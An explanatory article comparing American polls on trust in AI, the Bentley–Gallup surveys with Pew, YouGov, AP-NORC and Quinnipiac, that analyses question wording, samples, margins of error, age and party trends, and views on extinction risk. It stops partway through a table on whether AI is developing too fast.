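# How the Bentley–Gallup surveys of American trust in AI compare with Pew, YouGov, AP-NORC and AI Policy Institute polls

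## The Bentley–Gallup surveys: what they asked and found, 2023 to 2026

The Bentley–Gallup Business in Society survey is a yearly national poll of American adults about companies and their effect on society. Bentley University, a business-focused university in Massachusetts, conducts it with the polling company Gallup. Since 2023 the survey has included questions about artificial intelligence (AI). Most of the headlines come from two of these questions, on whether AI does more harm than good and how much people trust businesses to use it responsibly. Pew Research Center, YouGov, the AP-NORC Center and the AI Policy Institute also poll Americans about AI, but they ask different questions, and some find respondents in different ways.

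In the Bentley–Gallup surveys, the share of adults who say AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2024 and 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Trust in businesses' use of AI rose from 21% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then fell to 27% in 2026. In all four years, at least half of respondents said AI does equal amounts of harm and good, an answer that causes much of the difficulty in interpreting the survey.

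### Origins and authorship

Bentley and Gallup began their partnership in 2022. That June, Bentley University reported a first survey of 5,757 adults, then under the name Force for Good. The published AI results start with the second survey, in May 2023. AI has remained one of several topics. Bentley University's *Business in Society Report 2026* (2026) also covers price rises, workforce diversity and whether companies should take public stances.

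Several Gallup staff have presented the AI findings. The press release for the 2024 survey (Bentley University and Gallup, 2024) quoted Stephanie Marken, a senior partner at Gallup. Julie Ray wrote up the newest AI questions in *Americans Aren't Sold on Businesses Using AI in Advertising* (2026). Camille Lloyd, another Gallup researcher, directs the company's Center on Black Voices. Lloyd's part in reporting the Bentley survey is unclear, because the staff profile (Gallup, *Camille Lloyd*) does not mention it.

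### Samples, weights and margins

Gallup takes its respondents from a probability-based panel, a standing group of survey takers recruited by random selection so that nearly everyone in the population had a known chance of being invited. Gallup recruits members by dialling random landline and cellphone numbers and by sampling postal addresses. Members answer the Bentley questionnaire on the web. Bentley University and Gallup's *Bentley-Gallup Business in Society Survey 2024 Report* (2024) gives the fullest account of the method.

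The main alternative is an opt-in panel, a standing group of people who signed up to take surveys. Pollsters select samples from the panel and weight them to resemble the population. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a 2026 survey that used a similar method. A market research company filled quotas for gender, age, race, ethnicity and region from an online sample without random selection, and the researchers then adjusted the data. Even if quotas give a sample the right age mix, people who volunteer for online surveys may feel differently about technology than others their age, which is a problem for surveys about AI.

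Both kinds of poll rely on weighting, which means counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age and education. If a group makes up 20% of adults but only 10% of respondents, each respondent in that group counts double. Gallup weights the Bentley sample to match the Current Population Survey, a large government household survey.

The margin of error is the range around a result that reflects chance in drawing the sample, usually given at 95% confidence. If a pollster repeated a survey many times, about 95 in 100 results would fall within the margin of the figure a full count would give. The margin does not cover errors from question wording. For a simple random sample of n people, of whom a share p gives some answer, the 95% margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which is largest when p is 50%.

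Weighting makes the real margin of error larger than this formula gives, because a sample in which some people count double or triple holds less information than an unweighted sample of the same size. Pollsters call this loss the design effect. For the 3,007 people interviewed in 2025, the formula gives ±1.8 points, but the published margin, which includes the design effect, is ±2.8. The survey was therefore about as precise as a simple random sample of 1,200 people.

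Opt-in samples lack the random selection needed to calculate a margin of error. According to a methods note for an Ipsos poll on the U.S. Chamber of Commerce website, margins of error do not apply to online polls of this kind. The note gives a "credibility interval" instead, which is calculated differently.

The dates, samples and margins for the AI years come from Bentley University and Gallup's first AI release (2023), their 2024 report, the method pages of their *Bentley-Gallup Business in Society Survey 2025 Report* (2025), and Gallup's research page (2026). The research page gives the 2026 sample and dates but no margin, so the 2026 margin in the table is an estimate that assumes weighting reduced precision as much in 2026 as in 2025.

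| Year | Interviews | Adults | Largest margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | May 8–15 | 5,458 | ±1.8 points |
| 2024 | April 29–May 6 | 5,835 | ±2.1 points |
| 2025 | May 5–12 | 3,007 | ±2.8 points |
| 2026 | May 4–11 | 3,270 | about ±2.7 points (estimate) |

### The two core questions

Respondents complete the harm question, "In your opinion, does artificial intelligence…?", with one of three answers: more harm than good, equal amounts of harm and good, or more good than harm. The middle option lets them avoid choosing a side. The trust question, "In general, how much do you trust businesses to use artificial intelligence responsibly?", has no middle option. Its answers are "a lot", "some", "not much" and "not at all".

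Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) gives the 2026 results, except for the share who answered "not at all". That number comes from a news report, Harici's *US public trust in artificial intelligence drops*, which deserves some caution because it gives the wrong year for one of the harm figures. The "not much" shares for 2023, 2025 and 2026 were calculated by subtraction.

| Answer (% of adults) | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
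|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI does more harm than good | 40 | 31 | 31 | 39 |
| Equal amounts of harm and good | 50 | 56 | 57 | 52 |
| More good than harm | 10 | 13 | 12 | 9 |
| Trust businesses "a lot" or "some" | 21 | 23 | 31 | 27 |
| Trust businesses "not much" | 41 | 44 | 41 | 42 |
| Trust businesses "not at all" | 38 | 33 | 28 | 31 |

The lower half of the table shows the trend in trust more clearly than the single figure that Bentley and Gallup usually publicise. Between 2023 and 2025, trust rose by ten points and outright distrust ("not at all") fell by ten, while "not much" began and ended at 41%. Presumably some people moved from "not at all" to "not much" as others moved from "not much" to "some".

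Changes in perceived harm were also a poor guide to changes in trust. Perceived harm fell between 2023 and 2024, while trust hardly changed. Trust jumped the following year, while perceived harm stayed the same. By 2026, perceived harm was back at its 2023 level, but trust was still six points above its own. The two views are clearly related, though. In 2024, 55% of those who saw more harm than good in AI had no trust at all in businesses' use of it, compared with 16% of those who saw more good.

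### Did opinion really change in 2026?

Gallup reported two shifts between 2025 and 2026, a fall in trust from 31% to 27% and a rise in perceived harm from 31% to 39%. Each compares two samples, and each sample carries its own error. The margin on the difference is the square root of the two margins squared and added together:

√(2.8² + 2.7²) ≈ 3.9 points

The four-point fall in trust barely exceeds that threshold. The published margins apply to results near 50%, and they are narrower for shares around 30%, which lowers the threshold to about 3.5 points. But Gallup rounds to whole numbers, so the unrounded gap between the two samples could be anything from three to five points. A real fall is more likely than not, but its size is too uncertain to support strong conclusions. Gallup's description of trust as "down slightly" fits the evidence.

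Perceived harm rose by eight points, twice the margin of error on the difference. Even allowing for rounding, the rise is at least seven points, so chance in drawing the sample is not a plausible explanation. The nine-point drop in perceived harm between 2023 and 2024 and the eight-point rise in trust between 2024 and 2025 also exceed the margin. The two-point rise in trust from 2023 to 2024 does not, so most of the evidence for the "two years of gradual improvement" that Gallup described in 2026 comes from one year.

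Subgroup results need more care because their margins of error are wider. In 2024 Gallup noted that even people who call themselves extremely knowledgeable about AI were more likely to say it does more harm than good (31%) than more good than harm (22%). They made up 9% of the sample, or roughly 500 respondents. If weighting reduced precision as much for this group as for the whole sample, the nine-point gap is about as large as chance alone could produce.

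### What the headlines do with the answers

Gallup's *Americans Express Real Concerns About Artificial Intelligence* (2024) opened by stating that U.S. adults "see more harm than good" from AI. In that survey, 31% chose that answer and 56% said AI does equal amounts of harm and good. The statement is wrong as a description of American adults. It is defensible only as a comparison among people who picked a side, where harm led by more than two to one, as Gallup explained a few lines later. Bentley and Gallup nevertheless repeated it in a heading of the 2025 report, above text that put the equal-amounts share at 57%.

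A large share of respondents said AI does equal amounts of harm and good, so the results look negative or positive depending on which side they are counted with. In 2024, 87% of adults thought AI did at least as much harm as good, and 69% thought it did at least as much good as harm. Bentley and Gallup used the second grouping in 2023 when they described Black and Asian Americans as more positive about AI, because 67% of Black adults and 71% of Asian adults chose either "more good" or "equal amounts", compared with 59% of White adults. By the same measure, 60% of the whole public was positive, but the release's heading for the question was "Few Think AI Does More Good Than Harm".

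It is unclear what people mean by the middle option. Some probably think AI's harms and benefits are about equal. Others may have no opinion and choose the least committal answer, since the three published shares add up to 100%, with no "unsure" group. A tariff question in the 2025 survey allows a rough comparison. It used the same harm-and-good scale but also reported an unsure group: 53% saw more harm, 22% more good, 16% an equal mix, and 9% were unsure. Even if everyone who was unsure had chosen the middle option, its share would have been only 25%, less than half its share on AI. The middle option doesn't attract a majority on every subject, so the large neutral share on AI reflects something about how people see AI, whether that is balance or indecision.

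Press coverage distorted the answers to the trust question in a different way. After the 2023 survey, Tech.co's *Survey* said in its headline that 79% of Americans "Don't Trust Businesses With AI", and Tech Brew's *Americans side-eye AI in new Gallup poll* (2023) reported that four in five adults do not trust businesses to use it responsibly. The 79% combines those who answered "not much" (41%) with those who answered "not at all" (38%). People who answered "not much" expressed weak trust, so combining the two groups makes the share of Americans with no trust look about twice as large as it is.

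Bentley University has emphasized opposite ends of the trust scale in different years. Its 2024 page, *Americans don’t trust the way businesses use AI*, led with the 77% who answered "not much" or "not at all". The equivalent page a year later, *More Americans trust businesses to use AI*, led with the 31% who gave more trusting answers, though 69% still gave one of the two distrustful ones. Each headline accurately describes its own figure, but a reader who saw only the headlines would think the public had changed its mind, when distrust had fallen by only eight points.

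### Specific uses, and transparency as a remedy

Opinion is more one-sided when people are asked about a specific use of AI. In 2024, 85% of adults were somewhat or extremely concerned about AI in hiring decisions, 83% about AI driving vehicles and 80% about AI recommending medical advice. The 2025 figures were 83%, 81% and 78%, changes small enough to be due to chance. Of the six uses listed, help with homework or studying worried people least, but about two-thirds were still concerned about it in 2024. These questions also tilt towards concern, because respondents could say how concerned they were about a use but not how much they would welcome it, and "somewhat concerned" counts towards the total.

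Bentley–Gallup also asks adults whether AI does certain tasks better than people, worse, or about as well. In 2023 around two-thirds thought AI did worse at hiring recommendations, driving and medical advice, the same three uses that later topped the list of concerns. Majorities thought it did at least as well as people at tailoring online content and recommending products. By 2026 the share who rated AI worse than people had fallen by seven points for driving and five for medical advice, but had not changed for hiring. The overall harm figure ended the same period almost where it began, so doubts about AI's competence can explain only part of the unease.

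The survey's best-known practical finding comes from a 2024 question about what businesses could do "to most reduce Americans' concerns" about AI. Gallup let respondents choose up to two actions from a list it had written with Bentley. Being transparent about how they use AI in business came first with 57%, and no other action passed 34%. Bentley described this result as 57% who "say they'd be less concerned" if businesses were transparent. But the question was about Americans' concerns in general, and respondents were choosing the best options from a list, so someone who expected transparency to help only a little, or to help other people, could still have chosen it.

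The 2026 questions on advertising come closer to testing the idea, because they describe uses of AI that the company has clearly disclosed. Gallup found that 75% of adults accept businesses using AI to brainstorm or draft advertisements if they disclose it. But 62% call using AI to create people or voices unacceptable even when it is disclosed, so disclosure is evidently not enough when people object to the practice itself.

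### Party, and the meaning of "businesses"

Republicans are the political group most likely to trust businesses with AI, but the share who do fell from 41% in 2025 to 35% in 2026, the largest drop of any party group. That six-point change could be due to chance, because Republicans make up perhaps three in ten respondents, which gives a margin of error of about five points in each year. Gallup found the sharpest turn against AI among adults under 30. Republicans are also less likely than Democrats to view businesses' use of AI in advertising negatively (36% versus 59%).

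Some of this gap probably comes from Republicans' greater trust in businesses generally, rather than from their views on AI. In the 2025 survey, 57% of Republicans expressed at least some trust in businesses to act in society's best interest, compared with 39% of Democrats and 39% of independents. Among all adults, 43% expressed this general trust in 2025, while 31% trusted businesses' use of AI. In 2026 the figures were 41% and 27%. The difference, which was 12 points in 2025 and 14 in 2026, is a better measure of how much AI adds to people's doubts than the AI figure alone.

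The word "businesses" also covers both firms that use AI, such as a bank that screens loan applications with software it bought or a shop with a chatbot, and firms that build it, such as a laboratory that trains the most advanced models. The question does not define "responsibly" either, so one respondent may take it to mean protecting personal data and another keeping staff employed.

The published AI questions from 2023 to 2026 cover harm, trust, jobs, knowledge of AI, its performance at particular tasks, concern about particular uses and what businesses could do to ease concern. None covers government regulation, which Gallup has addressed in a separate survey, or the possibility of humans losing control of AI systems or going extinct. Tech Brew introduced the 2023 results by mentioning the months of worry over whether AI would doom humanity, but the survey had no question about that.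 The Bentley–Gallup figures also cannot show how many Americans think AI does equal amounts of harm and good today but still want strict laws for the companies that develop it.

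## Pew Research Center: concern, jobs and a different trend

Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organisation, asks Americans whether they are more concerned or more excited about AI, while Bentley and Gallup ask whether AI does more harm or more good. In 2026, only 9% of adults gave the positive answer in each survey. But between 2023 and 2025, the share who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good fell by nine points, while the share who told Pew they were more concerned than excited fell by only two.

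### The panel and the question

Pew surveys members of its American Trends Panel, which is probability-based, like Gallup's panel. Since 2018, Pew has recruited members by mail. It sends a letter and an advance incentive to randomly chosen households on a Postal Service list that covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population (Pew Research Center, 2026).

Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) reports that 3,488 of the 4,069 panel members selected for the June 2026 survey took part, a response rate of 86%. The rate is 3% when it also accounts for everyone who turned down the original invitation or later left the panel. Even after weighting, people who join and stay may differ from people who refuse, and the published margin of ±1.8 points does not cover any error this causes.

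Pew asks people how they feel about "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life". They can say they are more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. The series below comes from Pew's topline for the June survey, which lists the exact questions and overall results (Pew Research Center, 2026).

| Survey dates | More concerned (%) | Equally concerned and excited (%) | More excited (%) |
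|---|---|---|---|
| November 1–7, 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 |
| December 12–18, 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 |
| July 31–August 6, 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 |
| August 12–18, 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 |
| June 9–15, 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 |
| June 22–28, 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 |

Pew worded the question differently in 2021, referring to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and first explaining that such programs learn tasks people typically do. Pew treats both versions as one series, and the 2021 and 2022 results are close enough that the new wording probably made little difference.

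Pew has also interviewed some panel members by telephone since June 2024. Before then, everyone answered online. The change is unlikely to have affected the trend much, because concern differed by only one point between the 2023 and 2024 surveys and few people answer by telephone. In a large 2026 survey on another subject, 341 people answered by telephone and more than 12,000 online.

The panel represents the general public, so its results can be generalized to all adults. For a 2025 report comparing the public with AI experts, Pew drew the experts from people who had written for or presented at AI conferences. No list of all AI experts exists to sample from, so the expert results describe only the people who answered.

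### The rise of 2023

Almost all of the increase in Pew's series came between December 2022 and early August 2023, when concern rose by 14 points. Gallup first asked about AI in the middle of that period, on May 8–15, 2023, and it is unclear how much of the rise had happened by then. The Bentley–Gallup series has no reading from before the rise, so its 40% in 2023 looks like a normal starting point when it may have been unusually high.

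Growing awareness of AI could explain the rise in concern, but the two did not move together in later years. The share of adults who had heard "a lot" about AI rose from 26% in December 2022 to 33% the following summer, according to the topline for a February 2026 survey (Pew Research Center, 2026). It rose another 14 points by June 2025, while concern fell by two points.

### Why the two trends differ

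This table shows how many percentage points each answer gained or lost.

| Answer | Pew, 2023–25 | Gallup, 2023–25 | Pew, 2025–26 | Gallup, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative (more concerned / more harm) | −2 | −9 | +2 | +8 |
| Middle option | +2 | +7 | −1 | −5 |
| Positive (more excited / more good) | 0 | +2 | −1 | −3 |

Chance can't explain the difference between Gallup's and Pew's trends from 2023 to 2025. The margin of error on Gallup's nine-point fall is about 3.3 points. Even with a generous three-point margin for Pew's change, the margin on the seven-point gap between the two falls is √(3.3² + 3²) ≈ 4.5 points.

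Pew's latest change, a two-point rise in concern from 2025 to 2026, could easily be due to chance. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) gives a sample of 5,023 for June 2025, and a Pew survey of similar size had a margin of ±1.6 points. The margin on the change is therefore about √(1.6² + 1.8²) ≈ 2.4 points, which is larger than the rise.

The Bentley–Gallup survey's focus on business might affect its results, because people who have just answered questions about companies may think of AI as something companies do. Because that focus has been the same every year, it could make every result higher or lower, but it could not explain why the results fell and then rose. Changes in the surrounding questions could explain that, and testing it would require an experiment that put the same AI question into two different questionnaires.

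The middle option clearly explains part of the difference. About 37% of Pew's respondents and over half of Gallup's choose it, and most of the people who left Gallup's "more harm" group by 2025 seem to have moved there. Someone who is almost undecided between "more harm" and "equal amounts" needs only a small change of mind to switch. But Pew's question also has a middle option, and few people moved in or out of it, so the option alone does not explain the difference.

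The remaining explanation is that one question measures a feeling and the other a judgement. A person can become less convinced that AI is harmful and still feel uneasy about having more of it in daily life. Answers to two other questions from 2026 support this explanation.

In February, Pew asked 5,119 adults to judge the "impact of artificial intelligence (AI) on society over the next 20 years". Forty percent expected a negative impact, 16% a positive one, and 31% an equally positive and negative one. Another 13% were not sure, an answer missing from Gallup's results. The 40% expecting a negative impact was almost the same as the 39% who told Gallup in May that AI does more harm than good, and well below the 52% who told Pew in June that they were more concerned than excited.

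The other evidence comes from Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone poll of 1,397 adults with a margin of error of ±3.3 points. In March 2026, 55% said AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up from 44% in April 2025. Responses to Quinnipiac's harm question moved in the same direction as Gallup's over roughly the same year, while responses to Pew's question about feelings barely moved. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 80% were very or somewhat concerned about AI, which means many concerned people did not expect AI to do them more harm than good. None of this evidence is decisive. A proper test would ask the same people both Pew's and Gallup's questions for several years.

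### How negative is the middle?

Quinnipiac's harm question has no middle option, so its results give a rough idea of how the people in Gallup's middle group might lean. In Quinnipiac's poll, 55% chose harm, 16 points more than in Gallup's, and 34% chose good, 25 points more. This suggests that Gallup's middle group is not mostly hostile to AI.

The comparison is flawed because Quinnipiac asked about people's own lives, and people are less gloomy about AI's effect on those than on society. In Pew's February survey, 31% expected AI to affect them personally for the worse and 23% for the better, a much narrower gap than for society. Still, Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys with random samples, including those by Pew, Gallup and Quinnipiac, and found more negative than positive views in every one.

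Opinion is less divided on speed. In February, Pew asked whether artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace. Sixty-three percent said too quickly, 19% about the right pace and 2% too slowly, while 16% were not sure. These answers don't show what respondents think anyone should do about the pace.

The February survey also included a question similar to Gallup's on trust, about confidence in "U.S. companies to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly". A third of adults had at least some confidence, compared with 32% in August 2024. Gallup's figure for trust in businesses rose from 23% in 2024 to 31% in 2025, then fell to 27% in 2026. Pew did not report a figure for 2025, so its results cannot be used to check Gallup's peak. Pew's question also differs in scope because it explicitly covers companies that develop AI.

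### Jobs: four versions of one question

Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, but the size of the majority varies by poll. Gallup asks about the next 10 years, and the share expecting fewer U.S. jobs was 75% in 2023 and 2024, 73% in 2025 and 79% in 2026. Pew asks about the next 20 years and offers "not sure" as an answer. Quinnipiac sets no time limit and asks about "job opportunities for people". YouGov (2026), which polls an opt-in panel, asked whether AI would change the number of jobs available in the country.

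The last column leaves out people who were unsure or did not answer. Gallup's published pages on this question do not give the figures needed for that calculation.

| Poll | Earlier result: fewer jobs (%) | 2026 result: fewer jobs (%) | 2026, among those with an opinion (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | 73 (May 2025) | 79 (May) | – |
| Pew | 64 (August 2024) | 71 (June) | 83 |
| Quinnipiac | 56 (April 2025) | 70 (March) | 74 |
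| YouGov | no significant change since September 2025 | 63 (February) | 77 |

Pew's share is eight points lower than Gallup's, even though its question gives AI twice as long to eliminate jobs. A likely reason is Pew's "not sure" option, which 14% chose. Pew's share rises to 83% when those respondents are excluded. YouGov's share is eight points lower than Pew's, and the same adjustment narrows that gap only to six points.

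The polls agree more on trends than on levels. Gallup, Pew and Quinnipiac all recorded increases too large to be easily explained by chance. YouGov found no significant change, but its comparison begins in September 2025, and some of the increase may have happened by then.

Expecting fewer jobs in the country is also different from worrying about one's own job. In Quinnipiac's poll, 30% of employed adults were very or somewhat concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete. That was up from 21% a year earlier but less than half the share who expected job opportunities to shrink.

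### The turn among adults under 30

Pew's overall figure has remained stable, but Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows that age groups have moved in opposite directions.

| More concerned than excited (%) | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 31 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| Ages 30–49 | 34 | 34 | 48 | 47 | 48 | 51 |
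| Ages 50–64 | 41 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |
| Ages 65 and over | 43 | 45 | 61 | 59 | 56 | 59 |

Since 2023, concern has risen by 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. The share of young adults who are more excited than concerned has dropped from 25% in 2021 to 11%.

Gallup found the same shift. Among adults under 30, the share who say AI does more harm than good went from 30% in 2023 to 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. In the last year, the share with at least some trust in businesses' use of AI fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with none rose from 29% to 41%. The share expecting fewer jobs rose from 62% to 75%, and on Pew's jobs question it rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026.

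These results come from small subgroups. If people under 30 make up a fifth of each sample, the margin of error on a one-year change is about 5.4 points at Pew and 8.7 at Gallup. Pew's eight-point rise in concern and Gallup's 11-point rise in perceived harm both exceed those margins. Chance is even less likely to explain the rises because two separate samples agree.

The age figures also make the two surveys' trends between 2023 and 2025 look more alike. In both, young adults became more negative about AI while older adults became less negative. If under-30s are a fifth of adults, as assumed earlier, then among people aged 30 and over, perceived harm fell by about 13 points in Gallup's survey and concern fell by about four points in Pew's. The main difference left to explain is why older people's judgement of AI softened so much more than their feelings about it.

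Lack of familiarity is a poor explanation for young people's pessimism about AI. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older adults to use ChatGPT, yet 48% of those under 30 expect AI to affect society negatively, compared with 37% of people aged 50 and over. Worry about jobs probably contributes. In Quinnipiac's poll, Generation Z (born 1997 to 2008) stood out on jobs, with 81% expecting fewer opportunities, but was no more likely than adults overall to expect harm in daily life. Jobs can't be the whole explanation, because *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports that young adults have also grown more pessimistic since 2022 about what AI will do for patients' health.

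### Republicans and Democrats

In June 2025, Pew found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. A year later the figures were 49% and 56%, according to Roser. If each party's supporters make up a little under half of the sample, the five-point rise among Democrats is larger than chance would usually produce, while the Republican figure has not meaningfully changed. Only around one in ten in either party is more excited than concerned. Gallup found in the same year that Republicans trust businesses' use of AI more than Democrats do, but many Republicans are still uneasy about the technology.

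## YouGov and AP-NORC: trust in AI itself, its speed and human control

YouGov and the AP-NORC Center ask about subjects that the Bentley–Gallup survey leaves out, including trust in AI itself, the pace of its development, and the possibility that it could escape human control or threaten humanity. YouGov is a commercial polling company, and the AP-NORC Center is a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC at the University of Chicago. The two pollsters recruit respondents differently, but question wording usually explains more of the variation in results, except perhaps among young adults.

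### Paid volunteers and random recruits

YouGov pays people who sign up to its opt-in panel. To choose a sample, it uses a method called sample matching: it draws a random set of people from the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and then looks for panel members who resemble them. Rossell Hayes, Montgomery and Orth (2026), in *Immigration, Trump approval, Epstein, the 2026 election, AI, climate change*, describe using it to select 1,682 adult citizens for a February poll. YouGov then weights the answers by traits such as age, race and education, and by how people voted in past elections.

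YouGov also publishes a margin of error, which was ±3.8 points for *AI* (2026), its poll of 1,099 people in late March and early April. The formula for a simple random sample gives ±3.0 points. The weights had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.809, which raises the margin by a factor of √(1 + 0.809²) ≈ 1.29. This calculation treats the matched volunteers as a random sample.

AP-NORC uses the AmeriSpeak panel, which NORC recruits by random selection, and interviews members online or by telephone. Like YouGov, it adjusts for past voting. AP-NORC's *July 2026 Methodology* (2026) lists turnout and vote choice in the 2024 presidential election among its weighting targets. The two pollsters therefore differ mainly in how they recruit panel members.

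In 2023, Pew Research Center compared three opt-in samples and three probability-based panels by checking their answers against government statistics and other reliable benchmarks. The opt-in samples were off by 5.8 points on average and the probability-based panels by 2.6, and the opt-in errors were largest among young and Hispanic adults. Bogus answers are one cause. In another Pew test, 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. Some people click through surveys quickly to collect the reward, and others say yes to everything in the hope of qualifying for more. Pew's averages cover several suppliers, so they do not measure YouGov's accuracy in particular.

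Matching and weighting can correct the mix of people in a sample, but they cannot correct false answers. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) addresses this problem more directly by basing its weights partly on whether respondents passed attention checks, which are questions designed to catch people who are not reading. The method notes for YouGov's AI polls mention no such step, although the company may remove careless respondents before it reports results.

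A question in YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives a rough idea of how many answers are unserious. Asked to pick up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction, 3% of adults chose a zombie apocalypse. The share was 6% among those under 30 and close to zero among those 65 or over. Such answers barely affect a result of 60%, but they could make up a large part of a result of 5%.

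### Two questions about trust

YouGov found that 41% of adults distrusted AI in December 2025 and 58% did ten weeks later, in February 2026. The share who said they trusted AI also rose, from 31% to 35%. The two polls used different questions, so the rise in distrust may not reflect a sharp loss of trust. Gallup's question differs from both because it is about businesses. The polling website FiftyPlusOne breaks down the February answers in *Americans want AI for work, but oppose data centers near home*.

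| | YouGov, December 2025 | YouGov, February 2026 | Gallup, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | AI giving information or recommendations | AI in general | Businesses using AI responsibly |
| Trusting answers | "a lot" 5%, "somewhat" 26% | "a great deal" 7%, "a fair amount" 28% | "a lot" or "some" 27% |
| Neutral answer | 23% | none | none |
| Distrusting answers | "not much" 19%, "not at all" 22% | little or no trust 58% | "not much" 42%, "not at all" 31% |
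| Unsure or no answer | 5% | 7% | – |

The higher distrust in YouGov's February poll does not seem to be explained by people who would have chosen December's neutral answer having to pick a side and mostly picking distrust. In spring, YouGov asked how much people trusted AI to "provide accurate information", again with no neutral answer, and 47% expressed trust while 45% expressed distrust. Compared with December, trust was 16 points higher and distrust only four points higher. When the question was about information, leaving out the neutral answer seems to have raised trust more than distrust.

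The change of subject is therefore the more likely reason for the 58%. People asked about AI in general may also think of AI making decisions, which they trust much less. In a separate December survey of 1,187 adults, YouGov asked about trust in AI "to go beyond providing information and make decisions and/or take actions", and 18% expressed trust while 53% expressed distrust. In the spring, 64% had little or no trust in AI to make ethical decisions.

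Answer options can still change a result a lot. In that spring poll, 23% had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in AI to make ethical decisions. About two months later, YouGov (2026) asked "Do you trust AI to make ethical decisions?" with only yes, no and not sure as options, and 7% said yes. People with a fair amount of trust had no option that fit, and many probably chose "no" or "not sure".

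YouGov described trust as "declining" in December because 25% of adults said their trust in AI had fallen over the past year, while 21% said it had risen. A gap that small could easily be due to chance, and people may misremember how much they trusted AI a year ago.

None of these questions is a good substitute for Gallup's. A person can trust a chatbot's answers and still distrust a bank that uses AI to screen loan applications. YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026) comes closer by asking whether people trust various groups "to use technology responsibly", but technology covers far more than AI. Quinnipiac University's September 2026 poll has a closer match, a question about trust in the leaders of AI companies. In that poll, 24% had a lot of trust or some trust in them, and 74% had little or none. Gallup's figures for businesses in May were 27% and 73%. Americans may trust the companies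 that build AI about as much as the companies that use it, although the surveys were four months apart.

### "Could", "will" and "likely"

Polls on whether AI threatens humanity produce majorities or small minorities depending on the question.

| What respondents said | Poll | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI could pose a threat to humanity | YouGov, December 2025 | 77 |
| Concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | Quinnipiac, September 2026 | 73 |
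| Concerned that AI will cause the end of the human race | YouGov, March–April 2026 | 45 |
| Agree that building artificial superintelligence would kill everyone | YouGov, May–June 2026 | 22 |
| Place AI among up to three most likely causes of extinction | YouGov, August 2025 | 16 |

The two highest results are close even though YouGov polls volunteers online and Quinnipiac polls by telephone. Both questions are about what AI "could" do, so respondents need only think the danger is possible to agree. They could also count mass unemployment or a war fought with AI weapons as a "threat to humanity". In Quinnipiac's poll, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about AI agents doing so on their own. The 73% is therefore a poor measure of how many Americans fear that AI will turn against people.

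The fourth question describes a much stronger belief. YouGov adapted it from AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that everyone will die if anybody builds a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than humans. Half of respondents disagreed and 28% were not sure.

People can also be concerned about an outcome without thinking it likely. In April 2023, YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) found that 46% of 20,810 adults were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. An earlier question in the survey had mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", which might have made people more worried, so YouGov polled another 1,000 citizens without that introduction. This time YouGov first asked how likely AI was to end humanity, skipped the concern question for the 10% who called it impossible, and also asked about eight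 other causes. Again, 46% were at least somewhat concerned about AI.

In the second poll, 44% thought AI was at least somewhat likely to end humanity, almost the same as the share who were concerned about it. The two shares were further apart for some other causes, such as an act of God, which 62% thought likely but only 42% were concerned about. People can think a danger is likely without worrying about it, or worry about an unlikely one because the consequences would be so severe. The similar shares for AI may therefore include partly different people.

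In the same poll, 43% were concerned about human extinction in general, while 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons causing it. These answers are inconsistent as judgements of risk, because extinction by nuclear weapons is only one kind of extinction. YouGov concluded that people are more likely to express concern when a specific cause is mentioned. The ranking of causes is more informative than the figure for AI alone, and AI ranked fifth of nine, behind nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change.

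YouGov has repeated the question, which makes the trend easier to interpret. Concern about extinction was 46% in April 2023, 43% that November and 45% in spring 2026. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports 36% from a late-2024 survey of 1,110 adults that used the same wording. If that survey belongs to the same series, concern fell and then recovered, much as perceived harm did in Gallup's surveys.

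Although overall concern has been stable, concern among liberals has risen from 42% in 2023 to 61%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, published around September 2026. Among conservatives it has barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

### Is AI developing too fast?

AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults on September 24–28, 2026, with a margin of error of ±2.9 points. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow. In May, YouGov (2026) found that 71% thought AI was moving too fast. The table adds YouGov's next poll and the February results in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). The last column leaves out people who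 were unsure.

| Poll, 2026 | Too fast (%) | About right (%) | Too slow (%) | Unsure (%) | Too fast, among those with an opinion (%) |
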